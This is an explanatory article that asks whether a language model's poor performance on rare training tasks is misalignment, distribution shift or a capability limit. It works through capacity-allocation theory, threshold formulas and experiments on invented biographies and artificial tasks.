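# Is a model's neglect of rare tasks misalignment or distribution shift?

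## What happens when a model neglects a rare task?

A machine learning model neglects a rare task when it performs poorly on a kind of problem that made up only a small part of its training data. The model has limited capacity, and common problems take up most of it. Its developers may not notice, because its average score across all problems stays high.

A model's neglect of a rare task seems to fall within two research fields, whose terms suggest different explanations of what went wrong. Distribution shift researchers study how models cope when the data they meet in use differ from their training data, while alignment researchers study whether models do what people intend.

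### Training on a mixture

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mostly by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. The people who assemble that text choose how much comes from each source. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes a mixture of about six trillion tokens that is 76.1% web pages, 13.6% academic documents, 6.89% computer code, and the rest smaller sources. English Wikipedia makes up 0.04% of it, or about 2.7 billion tokens, by the count in *SwaFlow* (2026), a study that trains other models on this mixture.

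A single source can contain several tasks. One web page may hold a recipe, some arithmetic and a paragraph in Amharic. The same task can also appear in many forms, so its true frequency is hard to measure. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Why Larger Models Learn More* by inserting artificial tasks into ordinary text at frequencies they controlled. For analysis, it helps to similarly treat training data as a *task mixture*, drawn from several tasks that each have a fixed share. A *rare task* is one that has a small share but that the designers still want done well. The second condition excludes the plentiful rare material in a training set that nobody wants a model to reproduce.

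During training, a program scores the model's predictions with a *training loss*, a number that grows as the predictions get worse, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) to bring the loss down. On a mixture, the loss is an average in which each task counts according to its share. Huang and colleagues write it as a weighted sum:

L = π₁ℓ₁ + π₂ℓ₂ + … + πₖℓₖ

Each π is the share of one task, each ℓ is the loss on that task, and the shares add up to 1. The sum has no term for how much the designers care about each task.

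*Capacity* is how much a model can store or represent, and the model's size limits it. A model with N parameters of b bits each can hold at most N × b bits of information, so one with 70 million 16-bit parameters can hold at most 1.12 billion bits. It can usefully store less than that.

A small model trained to minimize average loss can fail to learn a rare task even after thousands of repetitions. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 320,000 invented biographies into web text, then asked the trained models to complete facts such as a person's birthplace. Models with 70 million parameters scored near zero when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the training data, and improved steadily only above 30%. At 20%, accuracy stayed near zero even after each biography had appeared in training about 3,000 times. There is no fixed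 threshold for "rare". A fifth of the data was too little for that model and that many biographies, while larger models in the same experiments needed less.

### Task A and task B

Suppose developers train a model on task A, such as answering customers' questions in English, and task B, such as answering the same questions in Amharic. Task A makes up 99% of the training data and task B makes up 1%. After training, the model answers 98% of task A's questions correctly and 5% of task B's. Random guessing would also score 5% on task B if each question had twenty equally likely answers.

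The *per-task error* is the error rate on a single task, which is 2% for A and 95% for B. The *aggregate error* is the average of the per-task errors, weighted by each task's share. The figures below are for a test of 10,000 questions in the training proportions.

| Task | Share | Accuracy | Per-task error | Questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 98% | 2% | 9,900 | 198 |
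| B | 1% | 5% | 95% | 100 | 95 |
| Both | 100% | 97.07% | 2.93% | 10,000 | 293 |

The aggregate accuracy is (0.99 × 0.98) + (0.01 × 0.05) = 0.9702 + 0.0005 = 0.9707, or 97.07%. It looks good because B has little effect on it. A model that got every B question wrong would score 97.02%, and one that got every B question right would score 98.02%. Raising accuracy on A from 98% to 99% would improve the aggregate almost as much as raising accuracy on B from 0% to 100%.

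A team that chooses by aggregate accuracy can even pick the wrong model. Suppose a second model gets 97% right on each task. Most customers with a question in Amharic would want that one, yet its aggregate accuracy is 97.00%, slightly below that of the model that cannot do B. The last column of the table shows that 1% of the questions produce about a third of the first model's errors, but only someone who sorts the errors by task will see this.

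Similar failures are common in deployed language models. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) survey many of them in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*. Performance drops severely in Amharic and Sepedi, and models that do well on bar exam questions invent local statutes. In one study they cite, open-source models missed about 60% of the rare diseases in a set of patient cases, even when the prompt included the relevant signs and symptoms. Badhe and colleagues also criticize current evaluation practice for obscuring such failures. These cases are less clear-cut than the example, though, because scarce data is not the only cause. The software that cuts text into tokens also handles Amharic word forms badly, and Badhe and colleagues trace other losses to later stages of training and to the way models select words as they write.

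### Why both labels seem to fit

*Distribution shift* is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives later, written p_train ≠ p_test in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). The label seems to fit because B barely appeared in training but may dominate in use. If the company opens an office in Addis Ababa and half the questions now arrive in Amharic, accuracy falls from 97.07% to 51.5%. If 90% do, it falls to 14.3%, and to the people running the service, the model seems to have worked until the mix of questions changed.

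This kind of change, in which the same tasks occur in different proportions, is called *subpopulation shift*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a change in the mixture weights among groups. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) also treat neglect itself as part of subpopulation shift. They write that when the proportions differ between training and use, a model tends to concentrate on the majority groups and neglect the minority ones, and that a more even mix in use then makes the damage worse.

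The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *misalignment* as an AI system's tendency to use its capabilities in ways that go against what people intend or value. Neglect of B seems to fit because the designers wanted the model to do B and it doesn't. The training loss gave A 99 times the weight of B, even if nobody at the company thought English-speaking customers mattered 99 times as much. In describing how language models lose rare facts, Badhe and colleagues see a "fundamental misalignment" between the standard training objective and the goal of retaining facts. They apply the word to the objective, however, whereas the glossary applies it to how a system uses its capabilities.

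### Three questions under one label

The failure is hard to classify partly because a single label has to describe its cause, the conditions under which it appears, and whether the model's aims are at fault, and these can vary independently.

The cause in the example is stipulated: the model's limited capacity went to A because A dominated the loss. The scores of 98% and 5% alone do not establish this, since wrong answers in the Amharic training data or a fault in the software that reads the Amharic script could produce the same scores. In medical imaging, *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes systems that perform well on average but fail on clinically important subsets of patients, often because they rely on shortcuts such as marks that a particular site leaves in its images. The pattern of scores is the same as in the example, but relying on a shortcut is a different fault from lacking capacity.

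The model's error rate on B is 95%, even on a test with exactly the training proportions. When B questions become half of the test, the aggregate error rises from 2.93% to 48.5%, but the error on B stays the same. The change in proportions therefore caused the failure only if "the failure" means the aggregate error rather than the error on B. The safety report's glossary reserves the term "out-of-distribution failure" for failures on inputs, environments or tasks that a system did not encounter in training. This model did encounter B, though rarely, so its failure on B does not fit that definition.

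The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a paper on models that competently do the wrong thing, requires only that a model's behaviour be consistent with some goal other than the intended one. It explicitly does not require a desire or an internal representation of a goal. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) instead distinguish misalignment from mistakes by what the system knows. A misaligned system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, while a system that makes a mistake does not know that it will cause harm. For example, an AI agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a transmission line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. They define "knowing" very broadly, so that even an "instinctive" bias can count. Under their definitions, a wrong answer in Amharic could be either misalignment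 or a mistake. The model may not have a better answer, or it may have the right answer stored and still produce the wrong one, and a score of 5% is compatible with both.

The distinction matters because greater competence helps in one case and can hurt in the other. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of a system that plans using two learned parts, one that predicts what will happen next and one that predicts how much reward it will bring. Predicting events better would normally make the system fail less, but if its reward predictions are systematically wrong, it becomes better at reaching the wrong goal.

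There is also some evidence that a model's capability only partly predicts its alignment. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) compares how well models identify the task they are supposed to perform, separately from whether they can perform it. Capability accounted for 43% of the variation between models on GDPVal, a benchmark of professional work, and 50% on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. On both, a further 39% was unrelated to capability, although the statistical support for that component was weaker on GDPVal. Identifying the task is only a narrow part of what people mean by alignment.

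### A third candidate

If the model cannot do B because it lacks the needed skill or knowledge, its neglect of B is a *capability failure*. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, informally distinguishes this kind of failure from misalignment. It describes a system as misaligned if people want it to do some task and it is "capable" of the task but "chooses" not to do it. A system that fails because it lacks the ability is "just incompetent". The paper itself puts "capable" and "chooses" in quotation marks, which suggests that neither word should be taken too literally.

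*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) draws a similar distinction for reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. It separates an agent that keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal from one whose skills fail to carry over. Task B fits this distinction poorly because it is not a new situation and the model had hardly any skill to carry over.

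The plainer label, "incompetent", also leaves questions open. "Capable" may refer to what the model can do after training, which is 5% on B, or to what a model of that size could have learned. Huang and colleagues found that small models neglect rare tasks even when solutions that can express those tasks exist, so a model may lack a skill that it had room for. A model may also lack a skill for other reasons. One model may be too small to learn B under any training, another may have had room for B but lost it to A, and a third may have learned from bad Amharic data. All three would score 5%, and "incompetent" would describe them all.

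## Why does a model of limited size leave a rare task unlearned?

Training to minimize average loss favours using a model's capacity where it lowers that loss most. If a rare task offers a smaller reduction than the common tasks do, the best allocation can leave no capacity for the rare task. Gu and colleagues, whose 70-million-parameter models failed to learn the invented biographies, developed this explanation into a theory. It predicts how large a model must be, or how often a fact must appear, before the model starts to learn it.

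### Filling the knapsack

In the knapsack problem, someone has to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag with a weight limit can carry. Gu and colleagues compare a model's capacity to the bag. The items are the things the model could learn. An item's weight is the capacity needed to store it, and its value is how much storing it lowers the average loss.

If tasks can be learned in small pieces, the best way to use limited capacity is to give each unit to the task where it has the highest *marginal value*, meaning the reduction in average loss from one more unit of capacity. Marginal value depends on how much the extra unit lowers the loss on that task and on the task's share of the training data.

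For web text, the marginal value of capacity falls as the model learns more. The first units of capacity can store patterns that occur everywhere, such as common words and basic grammar, while later units store rarer patterns. For the biographies, marginal value stays constant until the model has stored every fact. Gu and colleagues assigned each person's facts at random, so knowing where one person was born doesn't help to predict where another was born. Every fact also appears about equally often. The thousandth fact therefore lowers the loss by as much as the first.

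This can leave a rare task with no capacity. For example, suppose a common task makes up 90% of the training data and a rare task makes up 10%. The rare task consists of three facts, and learning each one takes one unit of capacity and lowers the loss on the rare task by 3 points. On the common task, successive units of capacity lower the loss by 2, 1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 points.

Learning each rare fact lowers the average loss by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 points. The first four units of capacity used on the common task lower it by 1.8, 0.9, 0.45 and 0.36 points, so a model with only four units minimizes its loss by using them all on that task. A fifth unit would lower the loss by only 0.27 points on the common task, so the fifth, sixth and seventh units go to rare facts. If the rare task's share falls to 5%, each rare fact lowers the loss by only 0.15 points, and the first six units go to the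 common task.

| Capacity in units | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare facts learned at a 10% share | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rare facts learned at a 5% share | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The model with four units has enough room for all three rare facts. But storing even one of them would lose 0.36 points on the common task and gain only 0.3 on the rare one, which would raise the model's average loss. Neglecting the rare task completely is therefore optimal under the objective its designers gave it.

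### When learning begins

Gu and colleagues formalize a model of limited size as an *optimal bounded-capacity learner*. They measure what a trained model has learned by its mutual information with the data distribution, which is how much knowing the model reduces uncertainty about that distribution. The optimal learner with capacity M achieves the lowest expected loss possible when this information is at most M. The definition ignores how training works and assumes that the learner finds the best solution within its capacity, however many steps or examples that takes.

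The threshold comes from comparing two marginal values. Let r be the biographies' share of the training mixture and p the frequency of each fact within the biographies. Spending one more bit of capacity on biographies lowers the average loss by r × p.

For web text, researchers have repeatedly found that loss falls with model size along a power law. If m is the capacity spent on web text, the loss is

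C + A / m^α

where C is the loss that no amount of capacity removes, A sets the scale of the rest, and α sets how quickly it falls. The marginal value of another bit is the slope of this curve multiplied by the web text's share, or (1 − r) × αA / m^(α+1).

When all of the model's capacity is on web text, m equals M. The biographies get nothing as long as

r × p < (1 − r) × αA / M^(α+1)

There are three ways to express the point at which the two sides are equal:

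- The *critical model size* is the capacity at which learning begins for a given mixture: M* = [(1 − r)αA / (rp)]^(1/(α+1)).
- The *critical mixing ratio* is the share at which learning begins for a given model: r* = αA / (αA + pM^(α+1)).
- The *threshold frequency* is how often a single fact must appear in the whole mixture. A fact's frequency is f = r × p, and when r is small the threshold is approximately f* = αA / M^(α+1).

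Above the critical size, the model uses each extra bit of capacity to store biographies until it has stored them all. If the biographies contain H bits in total, this happens when capacity reaches M* + H. When H is small compared with M*, recall rises from none of the biographies to all of them over a narrow range of sizes, which looks like a jump on a graph. Gu and colleagues call this a phase transition, the term for abrupt physical changes such as water freezing.

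The estimated value of α is about 0.283, which makes the threshold frequency proportional to 1 / M^1.283, where M is the model's capacity. If capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, doubling a model's size lowers the threshold frequency by a factor of 2^1.283, or about 2.4. When the rare data's share is already small, halving it raises the critical size by a factor of 2^(1/1.283), or about 1.7. A fact that appears a tenth as often needs a model about six times as large.

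Measurements of the threshold frequency across models of different sizes gave an exponent of 1.152, where the theory predicted 1.283. With the measured exponent, doubling the model's size divides the threshold by about 2.2, and halving a task's share of the training data multiplies the critical size by about 1.8. The theory is right about the direction and roughly right about the rate, but the effect of a small error in the exponent would grow in a forecast for a model hundreds of times larger.

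### The biography experiments

Gu and colleagues trained their models from scratch, using the architecture of Pythia, an openly published family of language models. Each biography stated five facts about an invented person, such as a university and an employer, so the models could not have learned about these people from the web text. Random guessing would get 0.44% of the facts right.

Recall jumped at a critical model size, as it also did at a critical share of biographies. With the share fixed, models below the critical size memorized very few biographies, and models above it memorized most.

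A shortage of examples probably doesn't explain why the models below the threshold failed. The 70-million-parameter model saw each biography about 3,000 times over 512 billion tokens of training and still scored near zero. Gu and colleagues also trained a 410-million-parameter model for four times its original 32 billion tokens, so that it saw each biography about 200 times, and it too memorized almost nothing. These runs don't prove that no amount of training would have been enough.

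The small model could have stored all 320,000 biographies if it had not also been learning from web text. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, cite an earlier estimate that language models can store roughly two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, the model's 70 million parameters could hold 140 million bits, or about 87 bits for each of the 1.6 million facts in the biographies. That is more than enough, since picking one employer out of 300 takes about 8 bits and picking a date within two centuries takes about 16.

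Each fact in the biographies was rare, even though the biographies together made up 10% to 45% of the tokens in the main runs. At a 20% share, a single biography accounted for about one part in 1.6 million of the training data. Doubling the number of people without changing the total share would make each fact half as frequent, and would move the threshold as much as halving the share of an already small source.

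A task's share of the training mixture is not enough to predict whether a model will neglect it. A small model may learn a task that makes up 1% of the mixture if the task depends on a few rules that apply to every example, because those rules may appear often enough, but it may not learn a task that makes up 20% if that task depends on a million unrelated facts. Answering customers' questions in Amharic requires both rules and facts. Grammar recurs in every sentence, while many place names and local regulations appear only once or twice.

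### Skills and rules

Storing facts about invented people is a narrow kind of task, so Gu and colleagues also mixed in problems that ask for the slope of a line through two given points. The test uses points the model has not seen, so the model has to learn a procedure. They found the same kind of threshold. The knapsack picture can explain this too, with slightly different reasoning. If half a procedure gives no correct answers, the model either makes room for the whole procedure or leaves it out, and that alone can produce a jump in accuracy.

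Rules and facts can also compete for a model's limited capacity to store information. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides what a model retains into reusable rules, facts that the rules cannot predict, and a record of which examples were in the training set. All three share the same capacity, so a model that uses more of it for rules has less left for isolated facts. In experiments with artificial relations between entities, adding facts that followed from rules did not necessarily improve the models' ability to tell true isolated facts from false ones. More complex rules could require more capacity, while larger models reduced the competition.

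Xu and colleagues also calculate the errors a model must make when it has too little capacity to store the facts. They consider facts with no pattern to them, where true statements are a tiny fraction of the plausible ones. If a model can store R nats of information per fact (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and accepts every true statement, it must also accept at least e^(−R) of the false ones. That minimum is about 5% with 3 nats per fact and about 22% with 1.5, even if the training data included every true fact. A stricter model can accept fewer false statements, but only by also rejecting some true ones.

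Ordinary sources of training data also compete for capacity. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that a model's loss on one domain depends on the other domains' shares of the training data as well as its own. It attributes much of this to capacity, because changing the shares changes how much each skill matters to the average loss, and therefore how much capacity each domain receives. It treats the number of examples as a separate factor, which affects how well the model learns the skills that do fit. A rare task can suffer from too little capacity and from too few examples, but only the shortage of capacity produces the kind of neglect Gu and colleagues describe.

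### Evidence from released models

Researchers rarely know how often a fact appeared in a released model's training data, so Gu and colleagues used the subject's popularity on Wikipedia as a substitute. They took their questions from PopQA, a dataset about people, places and works that includes this popularity measure. For models from several families, they estimated how popular a subject had to be before the model could reliably answer questions about it. This threshold fell as models grew, roughly along a power law, as the theory predicts. But popularity is only a rough guide to frequency in training, and models in the same family can differ in more than size.

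Smith and colleagues tested how well 38 models recall academic literature by asking each for ten references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from fields with millions of published works to subjects with fewer than 50, and an automated system checked the titles, authors and other details. For 16 of the models, which had between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, model size and the number of works on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. Within individual model families, the two factors explained 74% to 94%.

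Accuracy in these tests rose along a smooth S-shaped curve, but individual facts could still have thresholds. A topic contains some facts that appear thousands of times and others that appear once, so growing models would pass the thresholds at different sizes, and average accuracy on the topic would rise gradually. Smith and colleagues also start from a threshold for each fact. In their account, however, a model recalls a fact when its signal is stronger than the interference from other facts stored in overlapping form, and the model need not have divided its capacity optimally. Their results support the roles of size and frequency but don't show which mechanism connects them.

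### What small test models can hide

Full-scale training is expensive, so developers often test data mixtures on small *proxy models* and use the best one for the large model. Thresholds can make the small models' results misleading. In the table above, raising the rare task's share from 5% to 10% doesn't change how many rare facts a model with four units of capacity learns, and it leaves less training data for the common task. A team experimenting at that size would have good reason to cut the rare data. But a model with seven units learns all three rare facts at a 10% share and only one at 5%.

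Gu and colleagues also conclude from their experiments that a good data mixture for a large model may be a poor one for a small model, and vice versa. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that as models grew, the best mixture contained a larger proportion of knowledge-heavy data and less mathematics and code.

Proxy models are still useful for many decisions. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) trained small proxies and models with 1 billion parameters on the same mixtures, then ranked the mixtures at each size by average performance on 52 tasks. The rank correlation with the larger models was about 0.9 for proxies with at least 15 million parameters (1 would mean identical rankings) and 0.73 for proxies with 1 million. But a sudden improvement on one task would have had little effect on the average, so a proxy can rank mixtures well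 overall and still be wrong about a rare task.

A proxy can rank mixtures wrongly for reasons other than limited capacity. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of preparing training data, using a 125-million-parameter proxy and 1-billion-parameter models whose training settings were tuned separately for each dataset. The learning rate controls how far each training step changes a model's parameters. When the proxy was trained at a standard learning rate, the two rankings disagreed badly, but at a much lower rate their correlation rose above 0.95. The proxy stayed the same size, so its capacity could not explain the difference. Lowering the learning rate may not help near a threshold, though, because it does not give a small model more capacity.

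### How close real models come to the optimum

The claim that neglect is optimal applies to an ideal learner, and real training can fall short of that ideal. *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) found that a model answers fewer factual questions correctly than its capacity allows whenever the training data contain more information than it can hold. The shortfall grows when some facts are much more common than others. Training a 110-million-parameter model on selected Wikipedia data, instead of the full dataset, increased the number of facts it memorized by a factor of 1.3. It then matched a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the full dataset.

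The original model may still have minimized its training loss, because models with the same loss can differ in accuracy. Suppose each fact has 256 equally likely values, which takes 8 bits to store, and a model has only 4 bits per fact. It could store half of the facts completely and know nothing about the rest, or it could narrow every fact down to 16 possibilities. Both give an average loss of 4 bits per fact, so the training objective does not favour either. But the model's answers would be about 50% accurate in the first case and about 6% in the second.

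The biography experiments mostly test recall of artificial facts, unrelated to anything else the model learns, in models far smaller than commercial ones. Real rare tasks often share something with common ones. A model that has learned to answer questions in English may need less extra capacity to answer them in Amharic than a model starting from nothing. The simple knapsack account omits this effect because it treats the capacity each task needs as independent of the other tasks learned.

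## Is a small model unable to do the rare task, or does training fail to teach it?

A small model could score 5% on a rare task for at least three reasons. There may be no setting of the model's parameters that performs the task. Such settings may exist, but the training mixture favours others because they lower the average loss more. Or the model may learn a little of the task from each example, then lose it while training on common tasks.

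The failure is a fixed property of the model only if no setting of its parameters would let it do the rare task. Otherwise, the same model could have learned the task from different data or by a different training method. Huang and colleagues studied how a model can neglect a task it could have learned, first in small artificial models they could analyse mathematically and then in language models with up to 4 billion parameters.

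### What a model could represent

Nearly all language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), what a transformer can compute depends on its depth (the number of layers), its width (how many numbers each layer uses to represent a token), its numerical precision and the length of the input, among other things. A transformer with too few layers for a computation will fail at it no matter what data it is trained on. But these are formal results, and the survey calls it a central challenge for the field to relate them to how trained models behave.

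A model can also fail to learn a task that it is formally able to perform. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) describes an artificial language in which every text consists of one repeated symbol. A transformer only has to copy the previous symbol, and the paper proves that suitable parameters exist for any number of symbols. Yet a transformer with 106 million parameters, not counting those that represent the symbols, had more trouble learning the language as the number of symbols grew from 1,024 to 131,072. All the symbols were equally common, so no competing task had used up the model's capacity. The paper attributes the difficulty to a bottleneck in the output layer, which the training signal has to pass through.

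Huang and colleagues chose artificial tasks that the models in their study could learn individually, so a lack of suitable parameters could not explain why a model neglected one of them.

### Which features a small model keeps

In the artificial setting, a model receives a list of random numbers and has to calculate several outputs from them. Each task depends on a set of *features*, which are particular combinations of the input numbers, and no two tasks share a feature. The model compresses the input into N values, one for each neuron in a shared layer, and calculates its answer from those values, so it can keep at most N features.

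Each feature has a strength, λ, which is how much the loss on its task rises if the model leaves it out. Since the average loss weights each task by its share, π, keeping a feature lowers it by

u = π × λ

Huang and colleagues call this product the feature's *utility*. They prove that the model with the lowest average loss keeps the N features with the highest utility. This is close to the knapsack account, except that every feature takes up exactly one neuron.

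For example, suppose tasks A and B again have shares of 99% and 1%. In both tasks, the jth feature has strength 1/j² (1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on), so B is no harder than A and only their shares differ. The table ranks the features by utility, and also shows the ranking if B's share were 5%.

| Rank | Feature, B at 1% | Utility | Feature, B at 5% | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's 1st | 0.9900 | A's 1st | 0.9500 |
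| 2 | A's 2nd | 0.2475 | A's 2nd | 0.2375 |
| 3 | A's 3rd | 0.1100 | A's 3rd | 0.1056 |
| 4 | A's 4th | 0.0619 | A's 4th | 0.0594 |
| 5 | A's 5th | 0.0396 | **B's 1st** | 0.0500 |
| 6 | A's 6th | 0.0275 | A's 5th | 0.0380 |
| 7 | A's 7th | 0.0202 | A's 6th | 0.0264 |
| 8 | A's 8th | 0.0155 | A's 7th | 0.0194 |
| 9 | A's 9th | 0.0122 | A's 8th | 0.0148 |
| 10 | **B's 1st** | 0.0100 | **B's 2nd** | 0.0125 |

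At a 1% share, B's first feature ranks tenth, just ahead of A's tenth feature at 0.0099, so a model with room for nine features learns nothing of B. Yet B's first feature alone carries about 61% of B's signal (1 / 1.645, where 1.645 is the approximate total strength of B's features).

The nine-feature model could represent most of B by giving up very little of A. If it replaced A's ninth feature with B's first, it would capture 61% of B's signal instead of none, and 92.9% of A's instead of 93.6%. But the average loss would rise from 0.1206 to 0.1228, so training favours the solution without B.

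If B's share rises to 5%, its first feature ranks fifth, so the same nine-feature model learns it. If the share falls to 0.1%, the feature ranks 32nd. In this example, a task ten times rarer needs about three times as many neurons.

The ranking depends on a task's complexity as well as its frequency. Huang and colleagues count a task as more complex if its signal spreads over more features. When they made the rarest tasks the most complex, frequency alone no longer predicted what a model would learn. The third feature of the rarest task had higher utility than some later features of more common tasks, and models learned it before those features.

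In tests with 32 such tasks, the models' losses closely matched what the ranking predicted. When each task had only one feature, a model with N neurons learned roughly the N most common tasks. Extending training from 100,000 steps to 1 million did not help with the rarer tasks, so the small models were not just learning slowly.

Real language models probably don't use exactly one neuron per feature. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills*, a news article about the study, mentions separate work at MIT in which models store more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the concepts overlap. The number of neurons would then only roughly indicate how many features fit, although storing one feature could still leave less room for others.

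### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

The ranking describes the best final state but not how training reaches it. Each training step adjusts the parameters according to the *gradient*, which shows how changing each parameter would affect the loss on a batch of examples. If most of the batch comes from A, the adjustment mostly helps A and may undo a change made for an earlier B example. This conflict is called *gradient interference*.

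Huang and colleagues prove that the pull of the common tasks is limited by how much the model still has to learn about them. The size of their combined gradient is at most

2 × √(u₁ × δ)

where u₁ is the highest utility among the common tasks' features and δ is the part of those tasks' signal, weighted by share, that the model has not captured. A wide model eventually captures nearly all of it, so δ approaches zero and the common tasks stop changing the model much. A narrow model runs out of neurons while there is still more of A to learn, so A's examples keep pulling on it.

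The simplest case is a single neuron that can point towards A's feature, towards B's, or anywhere in between. Each B example increases θ, the neuron's angle away from A's feature, and each A example reduces it. When θ is small, an A example multiplies θ by about 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, one B example increases θ by about 2%, but the next 99 A examples shrink it to about 14% of that value. In a simulation where B made up 10% of the examples, a single neuron learned mostly A, but when the model had two neurons, one learned A and the other learned B.

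Wider models can go through the same cycle with the lowest-ranked features they keep. In the example, a model with room for nine features might learn B's first feature from a run of B examples, but A's ninth feature has a higher utility and will eventually replace it. Huang and colleagues call this an update-and-forget loop. A model with ten neurons avoids this loop because B's first feature has a higher utility than A's tenth.

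### Changing the timing but not the share

The utility ranking depends on a task's share of the data, not on when its examples arrive. If forgetting between examples also matters, a model should learn less of a rare task when the task's examples arrive further apart. To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for a number of steps, then put enough examples into one batch to keep its overall share the same. With 512 examples per batch and a share of about 0.06%, that means about 20 rare examples after a gap of 64 steps and about 390 after a gap of 1,280.

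Longer gaps between injections of the rare task left models of every width worse at it by the end of training, and the drop was much steeper in narrow models. Narrow models learned some of the task from each injection but lost almost all of it before the next, while wide models kept enough to build on. The gaps had little effect on the frequent tasks.

The best allocation of capacity does not easily explain the result on its own, since model size and task shares stayed the same. The result suggests that a model may fail to learn a rare task it has the capacity to learn, because it forgets too much between examples.

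### The same pattern in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained five OLMo language models, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They added two invented tasks that were unlikely to occur in that text. Each task used 100 randomly chosen tokens, numbered 0 to 99.

In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by a third that shows whether the first number is smaller than the second. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" stands for "true". In the modular addition task, the third token stands for the sum of the first two numbers, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task had 10,000 possible examples, and the researchers kept half for testing. Training frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches.

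Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than smaller models. They also did well on test examples, so they had learned the rule and not just memorized the training examples. On modular addition, only the larger models at higher frequencies showed *grokking*, in which a model memorizes examples and later, often abruptly, learns the general rule.

A larger model might learn everything sooner. This is plausible for rare material because *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) found that models learn low-frequency tokens substantially later than common ones. Huang and colleagues checked this by comparing models at points in training where they predicted ordinary text equally well. When each batch contained about 10 to 100 comparison examples, models of all sizes had roughly the same loss on the task at those points, so size had only made learning more efficient.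 With one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving on the task at different levels, while the larger ones kept improving.

The timing of examples mattered for language models too. The researchers inserted one example in every batch, ten in every tenth batch, and so on up to 100 in every hundredth. Larger gaps led to a higher loss on the task, even though the total number of examples was the same.

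The models' internal representations followed the same pattern. To do the comparison task in general, a model needs to represent the order of all 100 tokens. Huang and colleagues found this order along a single direction in the model's internal activity. When they replaced one token's value along that direction with another's, the answer changed as expected 96% of the time, which shows the model was using it. The order was clearer in larger models and in models that had seen the task more often. For modular addition, larger models and those trained on it more often had more of the wave-like patterns that models are known to use for it.

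To look for gradient interference directly, the researchers also inserted 100 comparison examples every 100 batches and measured how closely each gradient matched the direction that would most improve the task. A score of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions. When the examples appeared, the score averaged 0.08 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 in the 300-million-parameter model. In the 20-million-parameter model, the score varied widely from batch to batch, mostly because of ordinary text. The part of the gradient that came from ordinary text averaged 0.10, plus or minus 0.09, compared with almost exactly zero in the 1-billion-parameter model.

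The small model's average is positive, so ordinary text was not steadily pushing it away from the task. The swings show that learning ordinary text kept disturbing the same neurons. They are weaker evidence that it erased what the model had learned, which the timing experiments support more directly.

Huang and colleagues describe their account as incomplete, and as complementary to explanations based on what a model can represent and how efficiently it learns from data. They did not test larger language models, or models trained on unusually large amounts of data for their size. They also chose frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo learns from ordinary text, so extremely rare tasks may behave differently. The language model experiments varied only task frequency because the complexity of a natural task is difficult to define.

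### When size is not the whole explanation

A model can also learn a rule well and then lose it for the rest of training. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained an 11.5-million-parameter model on web text and tested whether it would continue phrases such as "Sue cried because" with "she" or "he". By step 925, it followed the name's gender in 94% of test items. By around step 3,500, it scored near zero, although the training data had not changed. It still chose "he" correctly after boys' names. The general preference for "he" in web text had displaced the rule.

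The smaller Pythia models also learned this rule and then lost it, but the loss no longer occurred at 410 million parameters. This fits Huang and colleagues' account, as does the finding that models kept the rule when trained on text with many supporting examples. But when Li and Sreedhar added such examples to the web text, at up to three times their density in a collection of simple stories where the rule survived, no run produced a recovery that passed their checks. Making a rare pattern more frequent may not be enough if a more common pattern conflicts with it.

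Chance can also affect whether a small model learns a task. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models of five Pythia sizes ten times each, with different random starting values. Some of the smaller models learned to continue a repeated sequence, while others of the same size never did. All ten models succeeded at 160 million parameters, as did all ten at 410 million.

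Baherwani and colleagues trace this to *attention patterns*, which determine which earlier tokens a model draws on when it predicts the next one. When they copied a model's newly learned patterns into its previous saved version, that version gained most of the improvement. On an artificial task, steering a model towards the right pattern let it learn almost instantly. These models had enough capacity for the task but had trouble learning the solution. Larger models learned it earlier and more reliably, so a larger model's better performance does not by itself show that the smaller one lacked capacity.

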